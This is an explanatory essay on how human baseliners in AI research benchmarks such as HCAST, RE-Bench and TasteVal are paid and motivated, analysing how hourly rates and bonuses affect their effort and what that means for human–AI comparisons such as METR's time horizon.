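# Pay, bonuses and effort of human baseliners on machine learning research tasks

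## Human baseliners and what their results are used for

A human baseliner is a person recruited to attempt a test task so that evaluators can compare an AI system's results with human ones. The time or score that the baseliners achieve is the human baseline. Most raw results in machine learning are hard to interpret without one. If an AI system trains a small language model until its prediction error falls to 3.1, evaluators cannot tell from that number whether a competent researcher would have reached 2.9 or got stuck at 4.

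Claims that a model matches human experts at AI research usually compare it with people whom the evaluators paid to attempt the same tasks. These comparisons matter because the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all track how far AI can automate AI research, as Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for research judgment. Forecasts of when AI will surpass people also depend heavily on how fast that automation is progressing.

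### An example task

TasteVal contains eight machine learning research tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that solutions do not leak into AI training data, but they published the full instructions for a similar task that they did not use.

In that task, the researcher receives about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and has to pick 500 million of them to train a small language model on. Apart from a few settings such as the learning rate, the researcher cannot change the model's design or the training script. The score is the trained model's average prediction error on clean, unseen text, with every language counting equally, and lower is better. The researcher can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a high-end Nvidia graphics processor (GPU).

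The difficulty comes mostly from the text itself. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. An equal split would give each language about 55 million tokens, so the Zulu text would have to repeat more than four times, and it is far from clear whether that is a good use of the space. Much of the rest is cookie notices, menus, spam and machine translation. A researcher can use existing AI models to filter these out, but filtering takes some of the same 40 hours.

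The researcher repeatedly proposes an experiment, waits for the result and decides what to try next. A sensible first experiment is the equal split with no filtering and default settings, which gives nine separate error figures and some idea of which language is doing badly. In TasteVal, a separate AI coding agent writes the code and runs every experiment for both human and AI researchers, so that the result reflects the choice of experiments and not programming speed. The human runs still took a median of 67 hours of work.

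The benchmark's software stores the scores after each experiment and deletes the resulting model, which nobody wants. Evaluators would call this a low-stakes task, meaning that the result matters little to the person doing it beyond the pay.

### Who the baseliners are

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks, which take seconds. For the longer ones, METR contracted professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most came from universities in the world's top 100.

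The contractors' tasks came from two collections. HCAST covers software, machine learning and security. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of its tasks, ranging from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven machine learning research tasks of eight hours each, such as making a training script run faster or turning the old language model GPT-2 into a usable chatbot.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited a smaller and more specialised group of 24 people with research experience directly related to their task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. They paid each person to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

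Expert estimates of how long a task takes may be far too low, though they are faster and less expensive to get than baseliners' results. Kwa and colleagues report some evidence of this from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from open-source projects with time estimates attached. METR's baseliners tried four fixes estimated to take under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are few, but the gap is large. This is partly because the estimates assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and the baseliners had not.

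Familiarity made an even bigger difference on METR's own code. One fix took the maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. On the few fixes timed for both, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long, and the success rates of AI systems fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. That is a reason to hire outsiders, since an AI system in a test also starts without background knowledge. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. However, outsiders have less reason than a maintainer to care whether the fix works.

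### Time to target and fixed-time score

Evaluators measure human performance in two main ways. Time-to-target is the time people need to reach a set result. A fixed-time score is the quality of the result people reach within a set time or computing budget.

HCAST uses time to target. In one of its tasks, the baseliner has to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster. METR combines successful times with the geometric mean (for three numbers, the cube root of their product), so times of 4, 8 and 16 hours would give 8 hours. The ordinary average would be 9.3 hours, because the slowest time raises it more. METR (2026) put the difference between the two methods at about 25% across its tasks.

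RE-Bench uses a fixed-time score. Baseliners get eight hours and instructions to do as well as they can, and the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours becomes the mark that an AI system must reach. TasteVal fixes the computing budget instead. To see how such a score works, take the web-text task and suppose that a crude first attempt has an error of 4.0, the best human gets it down to 3.2, and an AI system gets it down to 3.0. The human has gained 0.8 and the AI system 1.0, so the AI system scores 1.25 times the human baseline. (These figures are invented, but Jaffe and Sherburn rescale their scores in the same way.)

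Low effort increases the time a baseliner needs to reach a target and worsens the score they reach in a fixed time. A distracted baseliner might need twelve hours for the trading program instead of eight. In the web-text task, the same person might stop improving at an error of 3.4, and the AI system's result would then rise from 1.25 to 1.67 times the human baseline, even though the system had not changed. The effect of low effort also depends on how time is counted. TasteVal's budget counts only the hours when the GPU is busy, so a baseliner can think slowly without using it up, but careless thinking still wastes experiments.

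Comparing final scores can give quite a different impression of the same work than comparing the time or computing needed to reach a given score. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to speed up a training script, with help from one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight. In TasteVal, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 finished with a score only 1.14 times the expert baseline, but it was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts when measured by the computing needed to reach a common score.

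### Time horizon and parity

An AI system's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve to the system's successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the system completes a task, *t* is the human completion time for that task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and *p* is one half. With a horizon of two hours and *β* equal to 1, the system should complete a one-hour task two times in three and a four-hour task one time in three. The formula does not include the time the AI system takes; METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks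 they complete. If every human completion time doubled, the horizon would double too.

The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

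In early 2025 Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of the best systems at around 110 minutes. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 METR's figure for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached about a human working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Human measurements have not fully kept pace. METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The human times for the much longer tasks in the November update are estimates.

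Parity is the claim that an AI system equals the human baseline on a stated measure, and the result can depend on the measure. In TasteVal, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 1.01 times the experts' final score but 0.84 times their computing efficiency, though the uncertainty is wide enough that either figure could lie above or below 1. Parity also depends on which human results form the baseline. TasteVal uses the best attempt at each task and RE-Bench uses an average, so the TasteVal baseline is harder to equal if the people are equally good.

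METR (2026) has proposed comparing people and AI agents by an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agents. Its first example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. People's pay therefore directly affects the result.

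### Where pay comes in

Evaluators put some effort into getting good results from an AI system, a process called elicitation. Before measuring a model's time horizon, METR's staff try the model on a small practice set, choose the software it will work through, and fix failures unrelated to ability. Jaffe and Sherburn ran almost every model at its highest reasoning setting, and their software did not let the models stop before the budget ran out.

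Opus 5.0 reached 0.58 times the experts' computing efficiency at low reasoning effort, 0.97 times at medium and 1.29 times at maximum. Changing this one setting took the model from well below the experts to somewhat above them, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Evaluators can't set a person's effort directly, but they can choose whom to hire, explain the task well and offer money.

Elicitation can be limited for AI models too, as Jaffe and Sherburn say theirs was. They spent an average of $282 on each run of their best model and $9,123 on each human run, including salary at $119 an hour. Spending more on the model might well have improved its results.

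The baseliners are paid strangers doing artificial tasks whose results do not matter to them, while evaluators set up the AI system to do its best. Does the pay make up for that, and if not, how much lower is the human baseline as a result?

Pay can affect how intensely and how fast people work, when they stop, and who takes part. Intensity is the hardest of these to observe. In the web-text task, one baseliner might read a few hundred documents in each language before using any GPU time, while another goes straight to the default settings. The GPU clock reads the same for both.

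People can work faster without thinking harder. METR offered its HCAST baseliners a bonus for finishing faster than other baseliners, which gave them a reason to skip breaks and also to skip checking their work. If they reach the target sooner, both the human time and the AI system's time horizon shrink. Under a fixed-time score, working faster improves the baseline only if the worker spends the time saved on the task.

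A baseliner who is stuck must weigh the chance of a bonus for continuing against the likely earnings from moving on to the next task. Kwa and colleagues concede that their pay scheme gave people a reason to give up early.

The offer also affects who accepts it. Terms that suit a freelance engineer may not persuade a senior researcher to take time away from a day job, and METR expects that top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would finish its tasks faster than its contractors did. Pay can therefore change the skill of the group without changing anyone's effort, and the longer times of a less skilled group look the same as those of people who were not trying very hard.

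## How baseliners are paid and what each term rewards

Evaluators can pay a baseliner for hours worked, for reaching a target, for beating the other baseliners, or for the quality of the result. Each term makes some ways of working more profitable than others, and on a low-stakes task the baseliner has few other reasons to choose between them.

### METR's pay formula for HCAST

In its recruitment notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, METR offered contractors $100 an hour and was willing to pay more to very skilled people. Applicants first did a paid assessment task lasting from 15 minutes to eight hours, and METR judged them on that rather than on their credentials. It expected the people it hired to work at least 16 hours.

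METR also offered two bonuses. The completion bonus, for reaching the task's target, was $50 multiplied by the average number of hours baseliners took to finish the task. The speed bonus, for reaching the target fastest, was $100 multiplied by the same average.

METR had raised its pay shortly before it posted the notice, so some baseliners worked for less. Nathan Witkin's essay *Against the METR graph*, which attacks the time horizon measure, quotes HCAST's published range of $50 to $100 an hour, plus $25 to $150 per hour in bonuses. Each bonus was the same proportion of hourly pay throughout that range. Someone on $50 who succeeded without being fastest got an extra $25 for each hour of the task's average time, and someone on $100 who won both the success and speed bonuses got an extra $150.

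The payment for one task is therefore

$$\text{pay} = w\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,w\,T\,C + w\,T\,F$$

where *w* is the hourly rate, *t* is the baseliner's own hours and *T* is the average hours for the task. *C* is 1 if the baseliner reaches the target and 0 otherwise, and *F* is 1 if nobody else reaches it faster. Kwa and colleagues mention that METR paid for up to eight hours per task, so *t* effectively stops at eight.

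The two bonuses are almost fixed fees, since a baseliner's own hours barely affect them. They grow with the average time a task takes, which keeps an eight-hour task about as attractive per hour as a 20-minute one. The table shows some possible results for a baseliner paid $80 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average.

| Result | Hours worked | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Total | Total per hour |
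|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the target | 4 | $320 | $0 | $320 | $80 |
| Reaches the target, not fastest | 5 | $400 | $160 | $560 | $112 |
| Reaches the target, not fastest | 4 | $320 | $160 | $480 | $120 |
| Reaches the target, fastest | 4 | $320 | $480 | $800 | $200 |
| Reaches the target, fastest | 3 | $240 | $480 | $720 | $240 |

METR promised to divide the bonus evenly among everyone who tried if nobody reached the target. The notice states this rule under the speed bonus. If it applies only to that bonus, three baseliners who all failed this task would get about $107 each.

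### Pay when the time or the budget is fixed

Kwa and colleagues report that RE-Bench baseliners came from the same pool and worked under the same incentives. But RE-Bench fixes the time at eight hours, so a bonus for finishing first cannot apply. According to METR's recruitment notice, the bonus on tasks with a continuous score goes instead to the person with the highest score. The notice does not name RE-Bench, and Kwa and colleagues do not spell out the bonus, but part of the pay on RE-Bench very likely depended on score.

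At $80 an hour, a baseliner would earn $640 for eight hours of work, and the one with the best score would earn another $640. The requirement for the completion bonus is less clear, because METR calculated the success threshold afterwards from the baseliners' average score.

Unlike a score-linked bonus, a prize for first place does not pay a little more for every improvement. A baseliner who feels sure of winning after five hours has no financial reason to keep improving the result. One who feels sure of losing may as well try a risky idea, since a bad score won't reduce their pay. If the idea fails, it lowers the average that AI systems have to match. Both effects are weaker when baseliners do not know how the others are doing.

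Everyone works for about eight hours on RE-Bench, so the hourly rate cannot reward taking longer. It pays for attendance, and a baseliner who makes little effort earns the same $640 as one who works hard, apart from the chance of the prize. Low effort also lowers the score that the AI system must reach.

Jaffe and Sherburn report no bonus for their TasteVal experts. At the average rate of $119 an hour, the 4 to 16 hours of reading beforehand would cost $476 to $1,904 per person, and the median 67 hours of work on the task would cost about $8,000. The experts could not stop early once they had a decent result, because the rules require every researcher, human or AI, to use the whole GPU budget.

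Thinking time does not use up the GPU budget, and no human run reached the only other limit, 120 hours of total elapsed time. An expert who spends a morning planning the next experiment therefore earns about $470 and gives up nothing. If the planning helps, the human score improves and becomes harder for an AI system to match. On HCAST, the same hourly rate can have the opposite effect, because a slow morning lengthens the human time and makes an AI system that completes the task look more capable.

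TasteVal's contract does not reward the score itself. In the web-text task, an expert would earn the same for an error of 3.4 as for 3.2. Using the best attempt at each task reduces the effect of low effort, because one indifferent expert does not lower the baseline if another tried hard.

### Fixed fees

Researchers in other fields often pay a fixed amount per session. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews pay in studies where people make decisions with help from AI. One team in the review paid £3.75 per completion and described it as £7.09 an hour, which implies about 32 minutes of work. Another estimated from a pilot within its own research group that the task took about an hour, and set the fee at $17.

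When a study pays a fixed fee, the hourly rate is only an estimate, since a participant who takes twice as long as expected earns half that rate. A fixed fee therefore rewards speed and gives participants no reason to check their answers. To offset this, researchers often add a bonus, most commonly for accuracy (£0.50 per correct answer in one case), and set its maximum by rule of thumb.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which compares game-playing AI systems with people, players got £7 for a session of 45 to 50 minutes and up to £3 more for their performance. The researchers reserved the right to withhold payment from anyone who quit early, deliberately avoided playing or let the timer run out without touching the controls.

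Idleness is easy to spot in a video game, but on a machine learning task, a baseliner who has not typed for ten minutes may be reading a loss curve, so evaluators should not dock their pay. METR's two bonuses together could reach 150% of the hourly pay for a task of average length, compared with at most 43% of base pay for the game players' bonus.

### What an hour of slow work earns

The baseliner in the earlier example earns $80 an hour on a four-hour task, with a completion bonus of $160 and a speed bonus of $320. This person might be able to finish in four hours but spread the work over five.

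The extra hour earns the baseliner $80 but lowers the chance of being fastest. The baseliner comes out ahead only if that chance falls by less than 25 percentage points, because 25% of the $320 bonus is $80. If the chance falls from 40% to 20%, the expected bonus drops by $64 and the baseliner gains $16 overall. If it falls from 60% to 20%, the expected bonus drops by $128 and the baseliner loses $48 overall.

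In general, adding *x* hours to a task with an average of *T* hours pays only if

$$\Delta P < \frac{x}{T}$$

where Δ*P* is the fall in the chance of being fastest. The hourly rate cancels out, so a raise from $50 to $100 does nothing to change the temptation. Only the delay as a fraction of the average time matters. (Witkin describes the average as covering all the baseliners on the task. If so, dawdling also raises the average slightly, and with three baseliners the break-even point moves from 25 to roughly 30 percentage points.)

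The formula treats small and large delays alike, but once a baseliner has no chance left of winning the speed bonus, further delay can't reduce that chance. If three evenly matched baseliners all expect to succeed, each has a one-in-three chance at the bonus, and that chance is worth about $107, or 80 minutes of hourly pay. Someone who gives it up by taking an extra half hour loses money, but someone who gives it up by taking an extra two hours earns $160 in hourly pay and comes out $53 ahead. The speed bonus therefore discourages small delays among people who might win, but does very little to discourage long ones, or any delay by people who know they are slow.

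This changes if another task is waiting that the baseliner has a 60% chance of completing in four hours. That chance is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful HCAST attempts out of about 460, or 62%. Those four hours would bring $320 in hourly pay and an expected $96 from the completion bonus, or $104 an hour. A one-in-three chance of being fastest, given success, would raise that to $120 an hour. Dawdling on the current task earns at most $80 an hour.

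Moving to a waiting task pays more on average, even if success is unlikely, because it offers the same hourly rate plus some chance of a bonus. The baseliner's best pace therefore depends on whether they run out of hours or tasks first.

A contractor who has set aside 16 hours earns $1,280 in hourly pay regardless of speed. Finishing four tasks in that time adds an expected $384 in completion bonuses, compared with $288 for three, so the contractor earns more by working faster. A contractor with plenty of free time and only three tasks left has the opposite incentive, because stretching those tasks from 12 hours to 16 adds $320 in hourly pay and costs at most $192 in expected speed bonuses.

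### Witkin's argument about hourly pay

Witkin argues that METR's pay scheme made human times longer than they should be. He writes that an hourly rate is "the worst thing you can do" when measuring how long a task takes, because baseliners earned more by taking longer. The speed bonus went only to the fastest person on each task, which made it "uncertain and unlikely". The average baseliner would therefore have done better by slowing down. He adds that most full-time software engineers draw a salary, so the baseliners' incentives also differed from those of the people they stood in for.

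Baseliners earned more by taking longer, but hours were only part of their pay. A baseliner who succeeded in average time without being the fastest got a third of their pay from the completion bonus. For the fastest baseliner, the completion bonus and the bonus for being fastest made up 60% of pay.

The point about salaries is weaker, because a salaried engineer also earns the same for a fast afternoon as for a slow one. But the engineer has a manager, colleagues waiting for the fix and a reputation in the office, all of which the baseliner lacks. These raise the stakes of the work, and METR could not reproduce them by changing how it calculated pay. Freelance contractors, whom METR cites as a comparison for its human times, also often bill by the hour.

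Witkin's description of the bonuses as a long shot fits only the speed bonus, and only for most people. Most attempts reached the target, so the completion bonus was likely. It gives no direct reason to hurry, since it is the same after three hours as after five. Witkin estimates around three successful baselines per task. The figure is closer to four without the 21 HCAST tasks that had only METR's own time estimates, so a typical successful baseliner had roughly a one-in-four chance of the speed bonus. On the four-hour task, that chance is worth $80 on average, exactly one hour's pay. Cautious baseliners may have valued it at less if they did not know how fast the others had been.

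METR recorded baseliners' screens and audio for manual review, mainly to prevent cheating, but the recordings also made blatant stalling risky. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes baseliners as working "under persistent scrutiny". The recruitment notice let people take breaks whenever they liked but said that METR would time them otherwise and expected them to work swiftly. A contractor who spent an hour on social media while being timed could reasonably fear getting no more tasks. Slow, plausible-looking work is much harder to catch because a reviewer would struggle to tell it from careful work.

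METR's staff watched and annotated 50 of the recordings. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they found that people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Across the sample, people also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to set up port forwarding. Witkin treats these findings, and the gap between contractors and METR's own maintainers, as strong evidence that the human times are inflated. They are good evidence that unfamiliarity slows people down, but hardly evidence about pay, because a baseliner on a fixed fee would have to read the same instructions.

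Slowing down made financial sense only if baseliners had no other paid work available. In that case, Witkin is right about the incentive, because the speed bonus was too small and too uncertain to cancel out what they gained from long delays. If another METR task or other paid work was waiting, slowing down lost them money.

The evidence mostly suggests that other tasks were available. Kwa and colleagues attribute some failed attempts to contractors giving up early to move on to tasks with higher expected earnings. The recruitment notice also suggests that METR was short of people more than of tasks, since METR had just raised its pay, wanted people to start as soon as possible and took applications on a rolling basis.

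How much work each person could get is less certain. Witkin counts 140 engineers and 563 attempts, or about four tasks each. Kwa and colleagues' totals imply about four and a half hours per attempt, or roughly 18 hours per person, slightly more than the 16 METR asked for. People may have stopped there because they preferred to do other things, so they had little reason to work slowly. But if they stopped because METR had no more tasks that suited them, they had an incentive to prolong the last one.

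Neither Witkin nor METR has compared the same tasks under different pay schemes. A commenter on Witkin's essay in the publication Transformer suggested that he write down predictions of how fast baseliners would work under different pay schemes, so that METR or another group could test the predictions. Witkin replied that he would consider it but was busy.

### Why METR paid open-source developers by the hour

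METR has defended hourly pay, but for a different kind of study. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked developers to list improvements they already planned to make to their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI tools for. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

Becker and colleagues paid developers $150 an hour for at least 20 hours of work, with a limit of around 40. They considered a bonus for each completed improvement, which would have encouraged developers to work as fast as possible. They decided against it because developers might split their work into smaller pieces to collect more bonuses, or lower their standards to finish sooner. They expected hourly pay to persuade developers to take part but otherwise have "minimal effect on their behavior". METR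 (2026) paid $50 an hour in its second study, which began in August 2025.

The study did not test this expectation, and developers had an incentive to work slowly. A developer who listed 20 hours of improvements could have stretched them towards the 40-hour limit and earned up to $3,000 more. But the developers maintained these projects and wanted the work done anyway, so time wasted on one fix delayed the next.

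Slow work would also have had little effect on this study's result. If a fix takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it, and hourly pay makes everyone 10% slower, the times become 110 and 131 minutes, and developers still take 19% longer with AI. Hourly pay would bias the comparison only if it slowed developers by a larger percentage in one condition than in the other.

HCAST has no such protection, because METR uses the human time itself and not a ratio between two human times, so the measurement includes every minute a baseliner wastes. HCAST baseliners also have no use for the finished program, so they lack one reason the developers have to work quickly.

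The objections to bonuses are also weaker on HCAST. METR chooses the tasks, so baseliners can't split one into several to earn more bonuses. Software checks the result against a set target, so lowering standards often means losing the bonus, though ugly code can still pass. It is therefore consistent for METR to pay bonuses on HCAST and only an hourly rate in the developer study. But even if hourly pay barely affects developers working on their own projects, that is little evidence of how it affects contractors working on METR's tasks.

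### How much slow work could change the results

If some HCAST baseliners did dawdle, METR's geometric mean would soften the effect of any one slow person. For example, three baseliners who need three, four and five hours have a combined time of 3.9 hours. The slowest has the least to lose by slowing down further. If that person took seven hours instead of five, which is 40% longer, the combined time would rise by 12%, to 4.4 hours.

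If every baseliner took 25% longer than necessary, correcting for the extra time would lower the early-2025 horizon from about 110 minutes to about 88. Kwa and colleagues measured one doubling every 207 days, and at that pace the difference amounts to a little over two months of AI progress. It would matter a good deal for a claim that a particular model had matched a group of people, but much less for a forecast several years ahead.

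An equal percentage error on every task would leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin acknowledges this but argues that the errors are unequal. He thinks engineers with the right specialism would finish long tasks much sooner but short ones only a little sooner, so AI time horizons would be growing more slowly than METR estimates.

That may be so, but the cause would be expertise. The pay formula gives no reason to expect more dawdling on long tasks, because the break-even point depends only on the delay as a fraction of the average time. If anything, the eight-hour limit on paid time leaves less room for dawdling, because a baseliner who stretches out a seven-hour task may run out of paid time before reaching the target.

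METR also argues that errors that grow with task length would barely affect the doubling time, because its longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest. Over that range, even a twofold error at one end changes the slope only slightly. However, Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, points out that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline. If METR's estimates for those tasks are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, and changing the baseliners' contracts would not fix that.

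## Effort as distinct from skill, and how it can be observed

Witkin thinks hourly pay lengthened the times METR recorded for humans, but unfamiliar material also lengthens them, and evaluators can't tell the two causes apart from the recorded time alone. To do so, they need a definition of effort that does not depend on the result and a way to observe it.

### What effort means

Effort is how intensely, and for how long, a person applies the skill they have. Kool and Botvinick (2018), in *Mental labour*, ask when people choose to invest mental effort and what determines its intensity. Researchers do not agree on a more precise definition of effort. In *Mental effort*, cognitive scientists call mental effort "one of the least well-defined theoretical constructs across fields", because psychology, education, engineering and AI research use the term inconsistently.

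Skill is what a person can do at full intensity. Familiarity is what they already know about the particular code, tools or data. Time spent is the number of hours on the clock, however well the person uses them. For a task with a set target, these combine roughly as

$$t = \frac{K + W/s}{i}$$

Here *t* is the time the person takes and *W* is the time the task would take an engineer of standard skill who already knows the material. *K* is the time the person needs to learn that material, *s* is their skill relative to the standard engineer, and *i* is their average intensity, from 0 to 1.

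Suppose the trading program is four hours' work for the standard engineer. At half intensity, that engineer takes eight hours. Someone with half the skill who works flat out also takes eight, and so does a hard-working engineer of standard skill who must first spend four hours learning CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. Better pay could speed up only the engineer who is working at half intensity. (The formula is a simplification, because people who aren't concentrating also make mistakes that create more work.)

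### Hard cases

An expert can get a good score with little effort. In the web-text task, someone who filters training data for a living might apply a familiar recipe, reach an error of 3.3 and spend the remaining GPU hours on small variations. That may beat most people, but it is still low effort if the same person could have reached 3.1 by trying harder. Judging effort therefore means comparing what someone did with what they could have done, and a ranking of different people's scores does not show this. AI tools make it easier to score well with little effort. RE-Bench baseliners could use them, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

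A novice might work 100 hours on the same task and finish at 3.9, barely better than a crude first attempt. A larger bonus would not improve this person's score much, though it might attract someone more skilled.

A slow, careful worker is harder to classify. Someone who tests every change to the trading program might take six hours where a colleague takes four. They work intensely but do more than the task requires. HCAST's software checks only whether the program reaches its target, so the extra reliability gets no credit and the two extra hours count the same as two hours of dawdling. An employer might well prefer the more reliable program. Under a fixed-time score, care can improve the result if it prevents wasted experiments.

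Evaluators can at least avoid counting rushed, poor work as fast work. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, a person's time counts only after expert reviewers have accepted the document. Anyone whose first version fails has to revise it until it passes, and scores zero for that task in the daily ranking that determines bonuses. The reviewers rely partly on judgment because they cannot check every detail. Their review sets a minimum quality for the work behind every recorded time, but a long time could still come from low skill or low effort.

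### How testing researchers detect low effort

Students often take tests that have no effect on their grades, and some of them do not try. The most obvious sign is answering too quickly to have read the question, which researchers call rapid guessing.

The OECD, which runs the international PISA school tests, describes a measure that Wise and Kong proposed in 2005, based on the time a student takes over each question. Their response-time effort index is the proportion of questions on which the student took long enough to have made a real attempt:

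$$\text{RTE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} S_q$$

The index is the share of questions on which a student's time reached the threshold for that question. A student who guesses rapidly on 6 of 40 questions has an index of 0.85.

Rios, Deng and Ihlenfeldt (2022), in *To What Degree Does Rapid Guessing Distort Aggregated Test Scores?*, combined 25 studies covering 443,264 people. On average, 28.3% of test-takers guessed rapidly at least once, and 6.9% of all answers were rapid guesses. Rapid guessing lowered average scores by 0.13 standard deviations. The measured rate depended on how short a response time had to be to count as a guess. Thresholds set at a chosen percentile of response times flagged 6.24% of answers, while a single cut-off for all questions, such as three seconds, flagged 2.68%.

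Response times reveal only blatant cases of low effort. A student who reads the question and spends a minute on it without trying hard still counts as fully engaged. Experiments that vary the reward can detect some of this milder slacking because they compare results across reward levels instead of looking for suspicious behaviour.

Researchers can also ask people how hard they tried, but the answers are unreliable. The OECD describes a German study in which students took a test under one of four conditions. Students in each condition said they would have tried harder under any of the other three. They may have been understating their effort so they could blame wrong answers on not trying. A paid baseliner instead has an incentive to overstate effort, since admitting to low effort could mean losing further work.

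### The risk of removing weak people

Once researchers have identified unmotivated test-takers, the simplest remedy is to drop their scores. This works only if those test-takers are about as able as everyone else.

Suppose five students would score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 if they all tried, an average of 70. The two weakest lose interest and score 45 and 35 instead, so the average falls to 64, which is 6 points too low. Deleting their scores raises it to 80, which is 10 points too high.

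In simulations, *Evaluating the Impact of Careless Responding on Aggregated-Scores* (Rios, Guo and colleagues, 2017) found that removing unmotivated people from the data inflated the average score by as much as 0.42 standard deviations when carelessness was related to ability. Leaving careless answers in lowered the average by around 0.20 standard deviations once they made up more than 6.25% of answers on an easy test, or 12.5% on a harder one. Deleting only the rapid guesses is usually safer, though it still assumes that each person's remaining answers reflect real effort.

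If evaluators mistake low skill for low effort and drop those baseliners, the people who remain reach the target sooner and score higher in a fixed time, so an AI system would look worse on either measure. The effect is larger in small groups. For three baseliners who take three, four and five hours, dropping the slowest cuts the geometric mean time from 3.9 hours to 3.5.

### What carries over to an eight-hour research task

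The response-time index is poorly suited to long research tasks. Wise and Gao (2017), in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*, note that it suits multiple-choice questions that people must answer before moving on. An eight-hour research task is a single question, and nobody can say how many minutes an honest attempt must last before the first experiment. A threshold could still catch someone who submits a guess ten minutes into a four-hour HCAST task. Kwa and colleagues say that METR's pay scheme encouraged quick guesses as well as early quitting. People have less reason to guess on RE-Bench because they have eight hours to improve their score.

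RE-Bench's requirement of seven to nine hours' work filters on time spent, so a baseliner who stays for eight hours at half intensity passes.

Subtracting idle stretches from a baseliner's time is similar to deleting a test taker's rapid guesses while keeping their other answers. METR already subtracts breaks that people declare. Undeclared idleness is harder to subtract because it can look like thinking.

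Activity logs are more promising. Rios and colleagues (2022) suggest recording actions such as mouse clicks and comparing each person's behaviour with that of typical engaged test-takers. In the web-text task, evaluators could see whether a baseliner looked at the nine separate error figures before proposing another experiment. But typical behaviour is harder to establish for a research task, which usually has two to four baseliners, than for a school test, which may have thousands of test-takers. Good researchers also work in different ways.

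### What the recordings and logs show

The time people spent on instructions in METR's 50 annotated recordings mostly affects short tasks. Kwa and colleagues point out that some of this time is fixed, regardless of the task's difficulty. Seven and a half minutes would be three quarters of a ten-minute task but less than 2% of an eight-hour one. For tasks that take seconds, METR started the clock only after people had read the general instructions.

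Human baseliners spent over 25% of their time recalling relevant information, which could matter more on long tasks. If the share were the same on an eight-hour task, recall would take over two hours. Current AI models rarely need to be reminded of such information, so the human time includes work that an AI system can skip.

The annotations do not show how fast people worked, but METR's reviewers saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their ability. That is better evidence of low effort than any breakdown of how they spent their time.

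Jaffe and Sherburn had logs of much longer attempts. The median expert worked 67 hours on a GPU budget of 40 hours, so the GPU was idle for at least 27 of those hours. Some of that time went to reading and planning, and some to waiting for the coding agent, which could take hours to write and run an experiment.

Experts could ask another AI model about the coding agent's progress. They did so in all 24 human runs, with a median of 28 questions per run. Only 69% of AI runs included such questions, with a median of four among those runs. The experts were evidently following the work, although 28 questions in 67 hours is only about one every two and a half hours, and some experts may have asked just because they were impatient.

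On average, the best human run on each task proposed 49 experiments and cancelled about five partway through, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 proposed 24 and cancelled fewer than one. Cancelling a failing experiment saves GPU time but requires someone to be watching it, which makes cancellations a sign of effort. The number of experiments is a poorer sign, because people typically changed one thing at a time while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into each experiment.

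In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the baseliners with the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied between identical training runs, and later ignored single improvements smaller than this variation. This takes patience and GPU time, and also the skill to know it is worth doing.

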